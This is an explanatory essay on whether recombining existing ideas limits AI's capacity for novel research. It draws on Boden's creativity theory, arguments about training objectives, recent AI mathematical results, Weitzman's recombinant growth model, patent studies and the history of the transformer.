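# Does recombining existing methods limit AI's capacity for new research?

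## What the dispute is about

Recombination means making something new by putting together existing ideas, methods or parts. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this very well. A researcher who asks one for a faster way to train a small network may get working code that combines tricks from two papers. People disagree about whether this skill makes the models capable of new research. Some hold that a combination of known pieces is not really new. Others reply that human inventors have never done anything else. A third group thinks the answer depends on the kind of search that research involves, in particular whether anyone can state its goal in advance.

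The disagreement matters in practice because AI companies want to automate AI research. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, brought together company researchers, academics and forecasters to discuss that prospect. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that some participants with strong views expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, while others expected an early plateau. Each group had a ready explanation for evidence that seemed to favour the other.

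### How language models and research agents work

A language model is a large neural network, which is a program made of many simple connected units. The strengths of the connections (the "weights") come from training rather than from a programmer's instructions. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers give the network an enormous amount of text and have it predict each next piece from the preceding text. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Over trillions of examples, the network learns grammar, facts and much of how mathematicians and programmers work, because all of this helps it predict the text.

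Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score sometimes reflects human preferences. In mathematics and coding, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, attributes a growing share of recent gains to training after the first stage and to extra computation while the model is answering.

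Both sides of the dispute can find support in how models are trained. Pre-training rewards a model for continuing text the way people have written it, which leads to the suspicion that models can only rearrange what people have already written. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards any answer that passes the check, even if nobody has written it before. But the model must first produce that answer by chance, and habits from pre-training shape which answers it tries.

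A research agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan, write code, run experiments, read the results and keep working for hours or days. One early example, The AI Scientist, lists ideas, drops those too close to published papers, tests the rest and writes them up. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, puts its cost at about $15 a paper. The survey also describes FARS, which produced 100 papers in 228 hours, and ARIS, which ran more than 20 experiments overnight, cut unsupported claims from its draft and raised the draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 through rounds of review and revision. These output figures do little to show whether agents can do new research. Kong and colleagues found agents strongest on structured tasks with an outside check and much weaker on work that required novelty or scientific judgment, and they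 note that ideas that look promising on paper often prove weaker when implemented.

### How machine learning research proceeds

A machine learning project begins when a researcher chooses a question, such as why training becomes unstable as a model grows. The researcher guesses at an answer, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it on specialised chips and tries to interpret the results. Usually the researcher then has to go back a step or two. If an idea holds up, the researcher writes a paper and submits it for peer review. A slower test follows, as other people try the method on their own models and either build on it or forget it.

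Toner and colleagues divide this work between two jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments from crashing and look for ways to save computation. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing time. In the same report, they rank the work by how hard it looks to automate. Engineering is the easiest, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy, meaning the direction of a whole research programme. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark, or standard test, for coming up with ideas or for strategy.

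Researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, described six kinds of work: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Epoch AI concluded from their accounts that hypotheses and planning are vital but take up relatively little of a project. An agent could therefore take over most of the hours in machine learning research without doing the part that people argue about. Epoch AI's later attempt at a full inventory, _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), lists more than sixty tasks and divides them most finely where the work needs "taste", because opinions about AI diverge there.

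Research taste is the ability to judge which ideas or questions are worth pursuing before the results are known. It matters in machine learning because experiments are expensive. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats taste as a multiplier on computing power, because whoever picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. But taste has limits. Toner and colleagues point out that in many fields even the best experts cannot reach an answer by reasoning alone and need the result of one trial to design the next.

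### Kinds of creativity and senses of "new"

Most writers on machine creativity use terms from Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. She considers an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and says people arrive at such ideas in three ways. *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to her book *The Creative Mind*, gives everyday examples of each.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Cartoonists did this when they drew Ken Livingstone, London's first elected mayor and a well-known keeper of newts, with a newt's crest and tail. Exploratory creativity searches within a style of thinking whose rules are already set; Boden compares it to turning off the motorway onto a side road already on the map. Transformational creativity changes the rules, like re-routing the motorway, so that people can think what they could not think before.

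Boden's best scientific example of a rule change, in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), comes from chemistry. She asks the reader to suppose that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, which would mean that benzene cannot be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was a ring, and this change opened up aromatic chemistry, which occupied chemists for many years.

These kinds have no sharp borders. Boden concedes that any rule change, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before, so someone has to judge whether a change is a tweak or something deeper. Whether a result is "only" a combination also depends on which parts one treats as basic, or as primitives. Rings and carbon atoms were both familiar before Kekulé, so anyone who takes them as primitives can describe his benzene as a combination of two old ideas. Anyone who starts from the rule that molecules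 are strings will see the same structure as breaking that rule. Many arguments about AI are disagreements over this choice of primitives, and often neither side has stated its choice.

Boden also thought, in 2009, that combination was the hardest of the three for a computer. A program could produce new pairings forever, but it lacked the ordinary adult's stock of knowledge, which tells a person which few pairings have any point. Language models have since acquired a very large stock of such knowledge, and expert opinion about what is hardest for AI has shifted accordingly. *Creativity in Machine Learning*, a 2026 white paper from the van der Schaar Lab, a Cambridge research group, credits AI models with combining ideas and exploring a defined problem deeply. It places the difficulty in transformation, which it describes as revising the formulation of the problem itself.

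The word "new" is also ambiguous. Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve has been creative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first.

A person can more easily have an idea that is new to them than one that is new to the world, but novelty to oneself is an awkward standard for a language model, whose training text very probably includes most of the scientific literature. To show that an idea is new to the model, an investigator has to rule out contamination, which means that the answer or something close to it was in the training data, and outsiders can seldom inspect that data. Whether an idea is new to the world is in some ways easier to check, because a literature search gives at least partial evidence.

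An idea can also be new in a way that changes later work, as Kekulé's ring did. Whether it does depends on other people and can take decades to show. Ignaz Semmelweis told doctors that washing their hands would prevent childbed fever, and they reviled him for it in his lifetime. Colleagues may ignore an idea that transforms the rules of a field, and a plain combination of known methods may reshape one. Boden reckons that most of what professional scientists contribute to history is exploration, and even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring possibilities that rare transformations had created. A critic who counts AI's work as research only if it transforms a field is applying a standard that most human researchers do not meet.

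### The argument in premises

The case for a limit on AI's research capacity can now be put in three lines:

1. Whatever an AI system produces is a recombination of what it learned.
2. Novel research needs more than recombination.
3. So AI's capacity for novel research is limited.

The conclusion follows only if "recombination" means the same thing in both premises. If the primitives being recombined are single words and symbols, the premise about AI is true, but it is equally true of everything Kekulé published, so the premise about research fails. If the primitives are whole methods, such as a particular training algorithm, the premise about research looks plausible, but the premise about AI becomes a factual claim that needs testing. Much of the argument's appeal comes from reading the premise about AI with small primitives and the premise about research with large ones.

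Both sides of the dispute are old. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing (1950) responded to a later version of her remark, that a machine can never do anything really new, by asking who could be certain that his own original work had not simply grown out of what he had been taught. He added that people undervalue working out the consequences of facts because they assume that anyone who grasps a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

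Those who believe in the limit defend both premises. To support the premise about AI, they can cite *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), which used a language model to split each AI-generated idea into a research question and the methods for answering it. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a question absent from the existing papers used as a starting point. Ideas that departed from earlier work did so mostly by modifying or recombining methods. But the pattern varied by field. Ideas in sociology and business raised new questions much more often than ideas in physics or computer science, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed limit inside the models.

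Economists who study innovation tend to reject the premise that research takes much more than recombination. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) starts from Martin Weitzman's 1998 account, in which new ideas come mainly from combining old ones. The paper treats AI as an aid to combining both closely and distantly related ideas, with the largest proportional benefit for the distant ones. On this account, skill at recombining is most of what a researcher needs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more modest argument in *Automating AI Research*. He grants that a few great discoveries take something extra but denies that progress has to wait for them.

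The remaining argument appeals to open-ended search, which keeps producing new results without a fixed measure of success and may change its goal. In fixed-target optimisation, its opposite, the measure is set in advance and does not change. People who describe frontier machine learning as open-ended disagree about what follows, and have drawn two conflicting conclusions.

Optimists reply that a model that can run experiments has more to work with than its training data, because it may learn something nobody knew from every result. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system described in AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation*, paired a language model with a program that ran and scored each candidate solution, and an evolutionary procedure selected among the candidates. The model's weights stayed frozen, so whatever the system found beyond the model's first guesses came from the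 loop of running, scoring and selecting candidates. However, FunSearch had a fixed score, so it is good evidence that search and experiment can help a system that recombines existing methods get beyond its starting point, but much weaker evidence about research in which no one supplies the score.

Pessimists base their case on that gap. According to the van der Schaar Lab's *From Phenomena to Problems*, even AI agents generally inherit someone else's framing of a problem and treat the definition of the task as settled. Some of the sceptics in Toner and colleagues' account suspect that the tasks AI now automates are unusually easy to describe and grade, in which case fast progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. This version of the argument does not depend on any claim about recombination, because a system might invent new methods for every goal people give it and still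 be unable to tell which goals are worth pursuing.

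## The view that AI can only recombine what it has learned

Many sceptics doubt that a model could invent a new method, even for a goal that people set, because they think its output always rearranges what people fed into it. There are four independent arguments for this view. According to the span argument, no neural network could escape this limit, however large or well trained. The other three mostly concern what developers now reward models for and what models have achieved so far, so better training or new results could overturn them.

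### The span argument

In *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, Jeffrey Heninger (2024) claims that people sometimes add an idea that is not a recombination of existing ones, and that neural networks never do. He borrows the term "span" from linear algebra, where the span of a set of vectors is everything one can reach by stretching them and adding them together. For example, two arrows lying flat on a table never combine into an arrow that points upwards. Similarly, the span of all the thoughts anyone has ever had is every recombination of those thoughts and their parts.

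Heninger bases his claim about networks on how they work. Each layer combines numbers from the layer before it, applies a simple function and passes on the result. The final output therefore depends only on the network's architecture (how its units connect), its training data, the input for that run and, sometimes, a random number generator. He concludes that any output is a recombination of these things.

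Heninger uses history to argue that people can enlarge the span. He reasons that there was once no thought on Earth and later there was, so living things must have enlarged the span at least once. His modern example is Nicaraguan Sign Language. In the late 1970s, Nicaragua brought deaf children together in a school where nobody knew a sign language and the teachers tried unsuccessfully to teach lip-reading. Most of the children had a few hundred home gestures and no grammar. By 1986, when a visiting American linguist studied them, they had a language with verb conjugation and some very unusual constructions. Heninger argues that a few hundred children could not have found grammar in under a decade by searching through possible gestures.

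He would be surprised if, by 2050, a model trained only on photographs and naturalistic art invented cubism, or one trained to prove theorems in Euclidean geometry invented hyperbolic geometry.

The same reasoning causes a problem when applied to brains. A person's output depends on genes, past experience, present surroundings and random noise in the cells. If that makes something a recombination, the Nicaraguan children were recombining too, using brains that evolution had already shaped for language. Heninger therefore needs something that brains have and networks lack. He points out that real neurons can amplify tiny disturbances and connect in loops, so the same input need not give the same output. But he says he does not know how brains enlarge the span. Amplified noise looks a lot like the random number generator already on his list, and a language model also has a loop, because each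 word it writes becomes part of its next input.

A span can also contain much that nobody knows. Combinations of two arrows on a table can reach every spot on its surface, including spots nobody has visited, as long as the arrows aren't parallel. Euclid's axioms and the rules of logic likewise determine theorems that no one has yet proved. A program that can negate an axiom can even reach hyperbolic geometry, which keeps Euclid's other axioms and denies the one about parallel lines.

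For language models the boundary is looser still. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Standard language models give every token a probability above zero, although some sampling methods discard the least likely ones. If none are discarded, a model can produce any text that fits within its length limit, including a correct theory that nobody has thought of. In practice, it might almost never do so. If the model had a 50% chance of choosing the right token at each of 100 steps, it would produce the full sequence about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

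Heninger discusses an apparent counterexample from chess, where programs advanced the pawn at the edge of the board more often than grandmasters did, and the grandmasters later learned the idea from them. He replies that the programs recombined moves, which they can search very fast, and did not create a strategy. He concedes that the limit he proposes would hardly matter if every creative act could be turned into a search over smaller parts, but he thinks some of those searches would be too large to complete. That may be true, but it is a different claim, about the efficiency of search, which can improve with better models and more computing power.

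The span also changes once a model can run experiments, because Heninger's list includes the input for each run of the model, and a research agent's input includes the measurements it has just taken. Even without experiments, a model can make explicit what its data only implies. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, cites an experiment in which researchers further trained an existing language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris.

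Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) still defend the claim of a limit in principle. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, they argue that a language model cannot do a task that requires any of three things: extrapolation outside the "convex hull" of the training data, causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not encode, or information that postdates the training data. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, which is a much tighter boundary than their span.

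To test this, they measured a short circuit containing diodes, which limit the voltage, and had a language model write scripts to generate the same kind of data. One prompt gave only basic circuit values, and another gave the full experimental procedure. Neither prompt produced realistic data. Real voltage and current readings have separate errors, so the measurements deviated from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms. The generated data deviated by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is the size of a computer's rounding error. When the prompt included the full procedure, every generated reading also stayed below 0.3 volts, too low to show the diodes' nonlinear behaviour.

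Kimuya and colleagues conclude that the boundary is structural, because fuller instructions did not remove it. Their result is a good reason not to let models make up measurements, but it is weak evidence about discovery because the model had no access to the circuit. A physicist who had to write down sensor readings without switching on the equipment would also be guessing.

### The rule-change argument

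In its white paper on creativity, the van der Schaar Lab accepts that models reach new results but doubts that they would question the terms of a problem. The lab starts from evidence that the use of AI tools is associated with a narrower range of scientific inquiry. It accepts that incentives may explain much of this, since researchers drift towards areas with plenty of data, but it also attributes the narrowing to the models' training objectives and to how optimisation works.

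Whether people train a model with correct labels or a reward, its score doesn't improve when it shows that the score measures the wrong thing. It can become excellent at solving problems as they are framed without getting any practice at reframing them.

Training that rewards AI for solving set problems might miss work like Évariste Galois's. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* episode (2026), Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, compares Galois with Niels Abel, another young mathematician who worked on fifth-degree equations. Abel proved that no general formula solves them. Galois then studied the symmetries behind such formulas, which led to group theory, now a basic part of mathematics and physics. Because Abel had already settled the main question, a reward for solving it would have gone to him, and Galois would have received little. Human judges also overlooked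 Galois's work. The academy rejected his papers, and about twenty years passed before Joseph Liouville took up his notes, then about another twenty before Camille Jordan built something like the modern theory.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, apply the argument to research agents. They distinguish interpolation between known examples and extrapolation beyond them from "hyperpolation", which leaves the space the examples define. If the examples are points on a line, interpolation fills the gaps, extrapolation extends the line, and hyperpolation moves off it into the surrounding plane. They credit agents with interpolation and extrapolation, citing a new formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 found by spotting a pattern in a series of simplified expressions. They say agents have not achieved hyperpolation, which they consider essential to changing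 a field's rules.

One objection to this view is that agents can now write their own tools, which might change what is possible. Franceschelli and Musolesi answer that these tools still come from a language model sampling from patterns in human language, so they fill gaps in the existing space. They allow for an exception if further training has pushed the model away from those patterns. Developers now do a lot of such training, so the exception could be large.

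The argument also has a gap, because a framing that stays fixed during training can change when someone uses the model. The training text contains many accounts of people who dropped an assumption and were right, and a user can ask a model to list a field's assumptions and work out what follows if each one is false. A model can easily produce rule changes this way, but picking the one worth pursuing is much harder, and the argument still mostly applies to that step.

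The view that AI can only recombine what it has learned is less useful as a prediction. Franceschelli and Musolesi call the question of how to test for transformational creativity open and possibly unsolvable, though they say some results would impress them, such as a new programming paradigm or a novel non-Euclidean geometry. After the fact, a critic can classify almost any lesser success as exploration, as the dispute over Kekulé's ring seems to suggest.

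The van der Schaar Lab does not present the limit as permanent. It writes that models struggle to revise a problem's formulation "without further capabilities", and proposes ways to create the right conditions. Its follow-up paper, *From Phenomena to Problems*, calls one missing capability "open-beginningness", the ability to judge, in the middle of other work, whether something unexpected deserves investigation before anyone knows what it means. Mould in a laboratory dish usually means a spoiled experiment, but Alexander Fleming judged that the mould that led to penicillin deserved a closer look. Developers cannot easily train this judgment because, when it is made, there is no correct answer to score it against.

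### The training-objective argument

In pre-training, a model learns to predict how a text continues, and the typical continuation is seldom a discovery. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told Fortune (2025) that in nearly all great discoveries and works of art, people want the most interesting result rather than the most likely one.

In Sanderson's thought experiment about text prediction, a person locked in a box receives a slip of paper with some text on it, predicts what comes next, and forgets doing so before the next slip arrives. After many rounds the predictions add up to an essay, which may be one the person would never have chosen to write. He thinks something similar could keep a model from using what it has learned. A question about number theory makes more number theory the likely continuation, while a valuable link to a distant field is, almost by definition,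 unlikely to come next.

The preceding text strongly affects what a language model is likely to write next. Halfway through an unusual proof, the most probable next line may be the unusual one the proof requires. But the model still has to arrive at the unusual approach, and simply making its choices more random tends to lower their quality.

The argument also fits pre-training better than it fits reinforcement learning, where a correct answer can earn a reward however improbable it was. But rewarding correct answers can narrow a model in its own way. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, worked out how this happens under several training methods. In one of them, STaR, a model learns from its own successful solutions. Suppose two ways of solving a problem are both correct, and the model uses them with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If ρ is the total probability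 of all correct solutions, then

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)/ρ

With p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.2 and no other correct solution, ρ is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.2. The more common solution's lead grows faster as it widens, and the other solution disappears even though it was just as good.

Under GRPO, the right-hand side is zero, so training does not favor one correct solution over another, but chance variation between batches of examples can still eliminate one. DPO, which learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, makes the probabilities of the preferred answers more equal, whether those answers differ in substance or only in wording.

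Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar then change the objective by adding a bonus for spreading probability over many solutions and a penalty for concentrating it on similar ones. Under their assumptions, they prove that training settles on a single stable mixture that keeps several strategies. The narrowing they describe therefore results from the choice of reward, which developers can change. However, their proof covers variety within a fixed, finite set of possible solutions and does not show that a model would pick a better problem.

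Sanderson himself treats the question as unsettled. By June 2026 he thought models were starting to connect distant fields, and he wanted to know what technical change had made that possible.

### The track-record argument

The best-known version of this argument is a question that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in an interview around 2023. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes Patel as saying that models had "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge memorized", yet had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. Even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much, Patel said, would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that a cure for one might work for the other. In February 2025, the post was less sure of its author's 2023 joke that models probably had made such connections and nobody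 had asked them.

Demski quoted Cole Wyeth, another writer on the same forum, as claiming that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Demski suspected this was wrong and repeated a rumour about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis. A model reportedly explained the problem and suggested a change that worked, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere online. Demski acknowledged that this was thin evidence and asked readers for better examples.

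In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern answered Patel's question without supposing a limit in principle. He noted that a deployed model's weights are frozen, so it cannot learn from its own work, and that it does nothing between requests, whereas people keep thinking in the background and sometimes have an idea days later. He proposed a program that repeatedly picks two stored facts at random, has one model look for a link, has another judge the link, and saves the good ones for further combination. Nearly all pairs would be useless, and a store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, which helps explain why no company runs such a search for an ordinary user. Gwern guessed that a good answer found this way might cost twenty times the usual amount or more.

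Wolf's version of this view requires more than new connections. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he recalls that he was a top student but turned out to be a mediocre researcher when he began a PhD. He could predict exam questions but could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thinks AI developers are producing the same kind of student. Their benchmarks consist of hard questions with known answers, whereas Copernicus had to reject what every authority of his day taught. Wolf says models do "manifold filling", meaning they fill in the gaps between things people already know.

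Events in 2026 refuted the strongest forms of the argument. In March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI because Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for weeks (Willison, 2026). In May, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes as simple to explain and mathematically deep. In the discussion under Demski's post, a commenter who appears to be Wyeth had said that proving any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had constructed it for the purpose, so "precisely zero" is now false by that standard.

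Patel accepted this, saying on his podcast in June that his old challenge had been met in mathematics and that he was "totally moving the goalpost". As possible new goalposts, he suggested finding interesting problems and creating concepts that unify fields or start new ones. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted three problems from well-known lists that AI had helped to solve that year, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR, which evaluates AI systems, still called this weak evidence that discovery in mathematics had sped up. Proofs concerning the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis followed in the autumn.

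Such results weaken Wolf's argument less, because he had allowed for them in advance. He expected AI to produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said it would not count. He compared it to "move 37", a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which he considered a brilliant answer to a question set by the rules of Go. Inventing Go would have impressed him more. His remark that models had created no knowledge by connecting unrelated facts now looks wrong, but his main claim, that they do not overturn what they have learned, has not been refuted.

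De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight and understanding, and that the AI proofs have not done so. If they are right, mathematicians have lost something they care about. But that would not show that the models only recombined known ideas, because an argument that nobody understands could still be new.

Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which fits the view that AI has yet to make a conceptual leap. But in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a problem of this sort would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. In October he still thought it was beyond current AI, and the proof came five weeks later. If experts can be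 that wrong about what a problem requires, the leaps AI has not made are a poor guide to which problems it cannot solve.

AI's research record is also short. Wolf estimates that all of science produces one or two paradigm shifts a year, so a few years without one from AI would not be surprising even if models could produce them. If a model had written something like Galois's notes in 2025, mathematicians might well not have recognised it yet.

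## The reply that all invention is recombination

Critics who complain that a model "only recombines" assume that human discoverers do something else. According to this reply, every human discovery is also a combination of ideas that the discoverer learned from other people or earlier work, so recombination has been enough for every discovery so far, including those that founded new fields. Even if critics proved that everything an AI system writes is a recombination, they would not have shown a limit peculiar to AI. They would still have to find some other difference between models and people, for example that models combine the wrong things.

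If all invention is recombination, then novel research doesn't need anything more. That would remove one reason for thinking that AI can't do research, but it wouldn't show that AI can.

People who make this reply often still doubt that models can produce some kinds of new idea. Jon Udell, a software developer quoted by Willison (2024), thinks there are very few genuinely novel ideas and does not expect language models to produce them. But he says most creative acts are new recombinations of known ideas and methods, and models make people much better at those. Masley, in *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, distinguishes new knowledge from new concepts. He asked Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts in Washington would cost as much as renovating the city's Union Station. The answer, roughly half a billion toasts, gave him a justified true belief that probably nobody had held before.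 But he finds it hard to imagine a model inventing the concept of negative numbers if its training data never hinted at them.

The strongest version of the reply does not include Masley's exception. Negative numbers developed slowly from subtraction and from keeping track of debts, so the people who invented them had plenty of hints too.

### Combination in economic theory

The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined innovation as creating "new combinations" of existing resources, and *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) traces a long line of theory back to him. The mathematician Henri Poincaré viewed his own work similarly. In a passage reproduced in *Henri Poincaré*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, he says that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects. But because there are infinitely many and most are of no interest, he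 concludes that "Invention is discernment, choice".

Poincaré thought even the word "choice" was slightly wrong, because it suggests a shopper looking through samples one at a time, and a lifetime would be too short for that. The useless combinations never entered his mind, and he could describe this filtering but not explain it. One evening, kept awake by black coffee, he felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together, and by morning he had established that a new class of functions existed.

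Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built the idea into a model of economic growth. He compared research to plant breeding, in which a successful cross becomes a new variety that breeders can cross again. The economist Matt Clancy works through the arithmetic in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. A stock of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose the stock starts at 100, researchers try every new pair, and 1% of the pairs work. Rounding down each time gives these figures:

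| Round | Ideas at the start | Pairs not yet tried | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

From the first round to the seventh, the stock of ideas grows about 176-fold while the number of untried pairs grows about 31,000-fold. If each trial cost $1 million, the output of the US economy in 2020 would have paid for 21 million trials, which is more than enough for the sixth round but far too few for the seventh. From then on, growth depends on how many trials society can afford, and extra pairs make no difference. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in generating ideas than in processing them into usable form.

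In Weitzman's model of economic growth, possible combinations of ideas are plentiful, but the capacity to test them is scarce. AI could therefore speed up research by making trials cheaper. The model gives less support to the argument that AI systems are good researchers because they combine ideas fluently.

Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* drops the assumption that a fixed share of combinations work. Instead, some are better than others, and very good ones are extremely rare. In Clancy's illustration, quality follows a bell curve centred on zero. Half of all combinations improve on a technology of quality 0, about one in six improves on quality 1, and fewer than one in three million improves on quality 5. Jones shows that the explosion in the number of combinations can balance the growing difficulty of finding better ones and produce steady growth. Clancy points out that this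 result holds only if researchers can sort through all the combinations for free and then spend money on the promising ones. If they had to pay to examine each one, progress would slow. The model therefore needs something like Poincaré's filter, but it includes no account of where that filter comes from.

The economist Brian Arthur applied the combinatorial view to technology as a whole. In 2006, he and Wolfgang Polak wrote that "new technologies are never created from nothing". Engineers build them from existing components, and each new technology can then become a component of others. Researchers can check this claim against records, unlike Poincaré's account of his sleepless night, but they must first decide what counts as a component.

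### Counting combinations in patents

In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied the US patents granted between 1790 and 2010. Patent examiners describe whatever is new in an invention with one or more technology codes, such as the code for using superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. If no existing code fits, they create one. Youn and colleagues treated each code as a component.

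Of these patents, 77% had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% of recent ones. About 60% of new patents combined a set of codes that no earlier patent had, and that share held steady for almost two centuries. New codes became much rarer relative to patents after about 1870. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention now proceeds almost entirely by combining existing technologies.

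Part of the slowdown in new codes may come from how the office keeps its records. When examiners create a code, they also add it to every earlier patent that fits. A code created in 1990 could therefore first appear in the data on a patent from 1880, which would make recent inventors look less original than they were. The finding about combinations is more robust, although it also depends on what examiners chose to give a separate code.

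### Taking the transformer apart

The transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, makes a good test case from machine learning because researchers had published most of its parts separately. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. The leading translation programs of the time were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. A transformer lets every word draw on all the others at once, through an operation called attention:

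Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network gives each word three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key to score how relevant the second word is to the first. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the result for each word is a weighted average of the values. The letter d stands for the length of the query and key lists.

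Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014. Other groups had since simplified attention's scoring step to a multiplication and let the words of a text attend to one another. The split between a half that reads the source sentence and a half that writes the translation also came from recurrent systems. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that deep networks are easier to train, came from image recognition in 2015. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, dates from 2016.

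These subtractions leave a few details and one large decision. One detail is the division by √d. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently with a variance of 1, their score has a variance of d. When d is 64, scores typically differ from zero by about 8, and a word that scores 8 higher than another gets about 3,000 times the weight. The network then attends to almost nothing else and learns very slowly. Dividing the scores by √64, or 8, reduces the ratio to about 2.7. Another detail is running several attention operations side by side so that each can track a different relationship between words.

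The main decision in designing the transformer was to remove recurrence, which most of the field then considered essential for handling language. Calling a removal a combination is odd, but even this step had precedents. In 2016 a group including one of the transformer's inventors used attention without recurrence on a smaller problem, judging whether one sentence follows from another. A month before the transformer appeared, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that replaced recurrence with a technique from image processing.

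The rest is mostly a judgement that attention could support a whole translation system by itself, and that judgement turned out to be right. The largest version trained for three and a half days on eight chips and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

The transformer supports the reply fairly well, since nearly all of its parts had already been published. But thousands of researchers could have read the same papers in 2016. Ten parts can form 1,023 different combinations before anyone decides how to connect them. Describing the transformer as one such combination does not explain why its inventors tried it.

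### The size of the primitives

Whether removing recurrence was a combination depends on which primitives we choose. If the primitives are optional components, leaving one out is an ordinary choice within a known set of designs. Someone who regards "language models read in order" as a rule of the field will see removing recurrence as breaking that rule, much as Kekulé's ring broke one.

In the patent data, the share of inventions that count as combinations depends on what one treats as the primitives. The patent office sorts its roughly 161,000 codes into 474 broad classes. About 88% of recent patents have more than one code, but about half of those take all their codes from a single class. So if classes are the primitives, only around 44% of recent patents combine anything. The patent on recombinant DNA, a technique that helped to found the biotechnology industry, had 24 codes, 20 of them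 from the same class. One can call it a combination of two dozen technologies or a development within a single field.

Primitives are less arbitrary in chemistry. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, split anti-allergy drugs into functional groups, small arrangements of atoms that govern how a molecule behaves. Chemists already use these groups, and standard software can find them. Among new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were new combinations of groups from earlier drugs, and 13% contained a group not seen before. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, the company's share price rose more when it patented a drug with a new group, and later patents cited these drugs more.

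Teng also built an economic model from these data. Without recombination, growth in the model fell by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero, because unused groups became harder to find. Rewards for new groups raised growth temporarily, while rewards for recombination raised it permanently. On these figures, an AI system that could only recombine could still do most of the work of drug invention but would miss the most valuable part.

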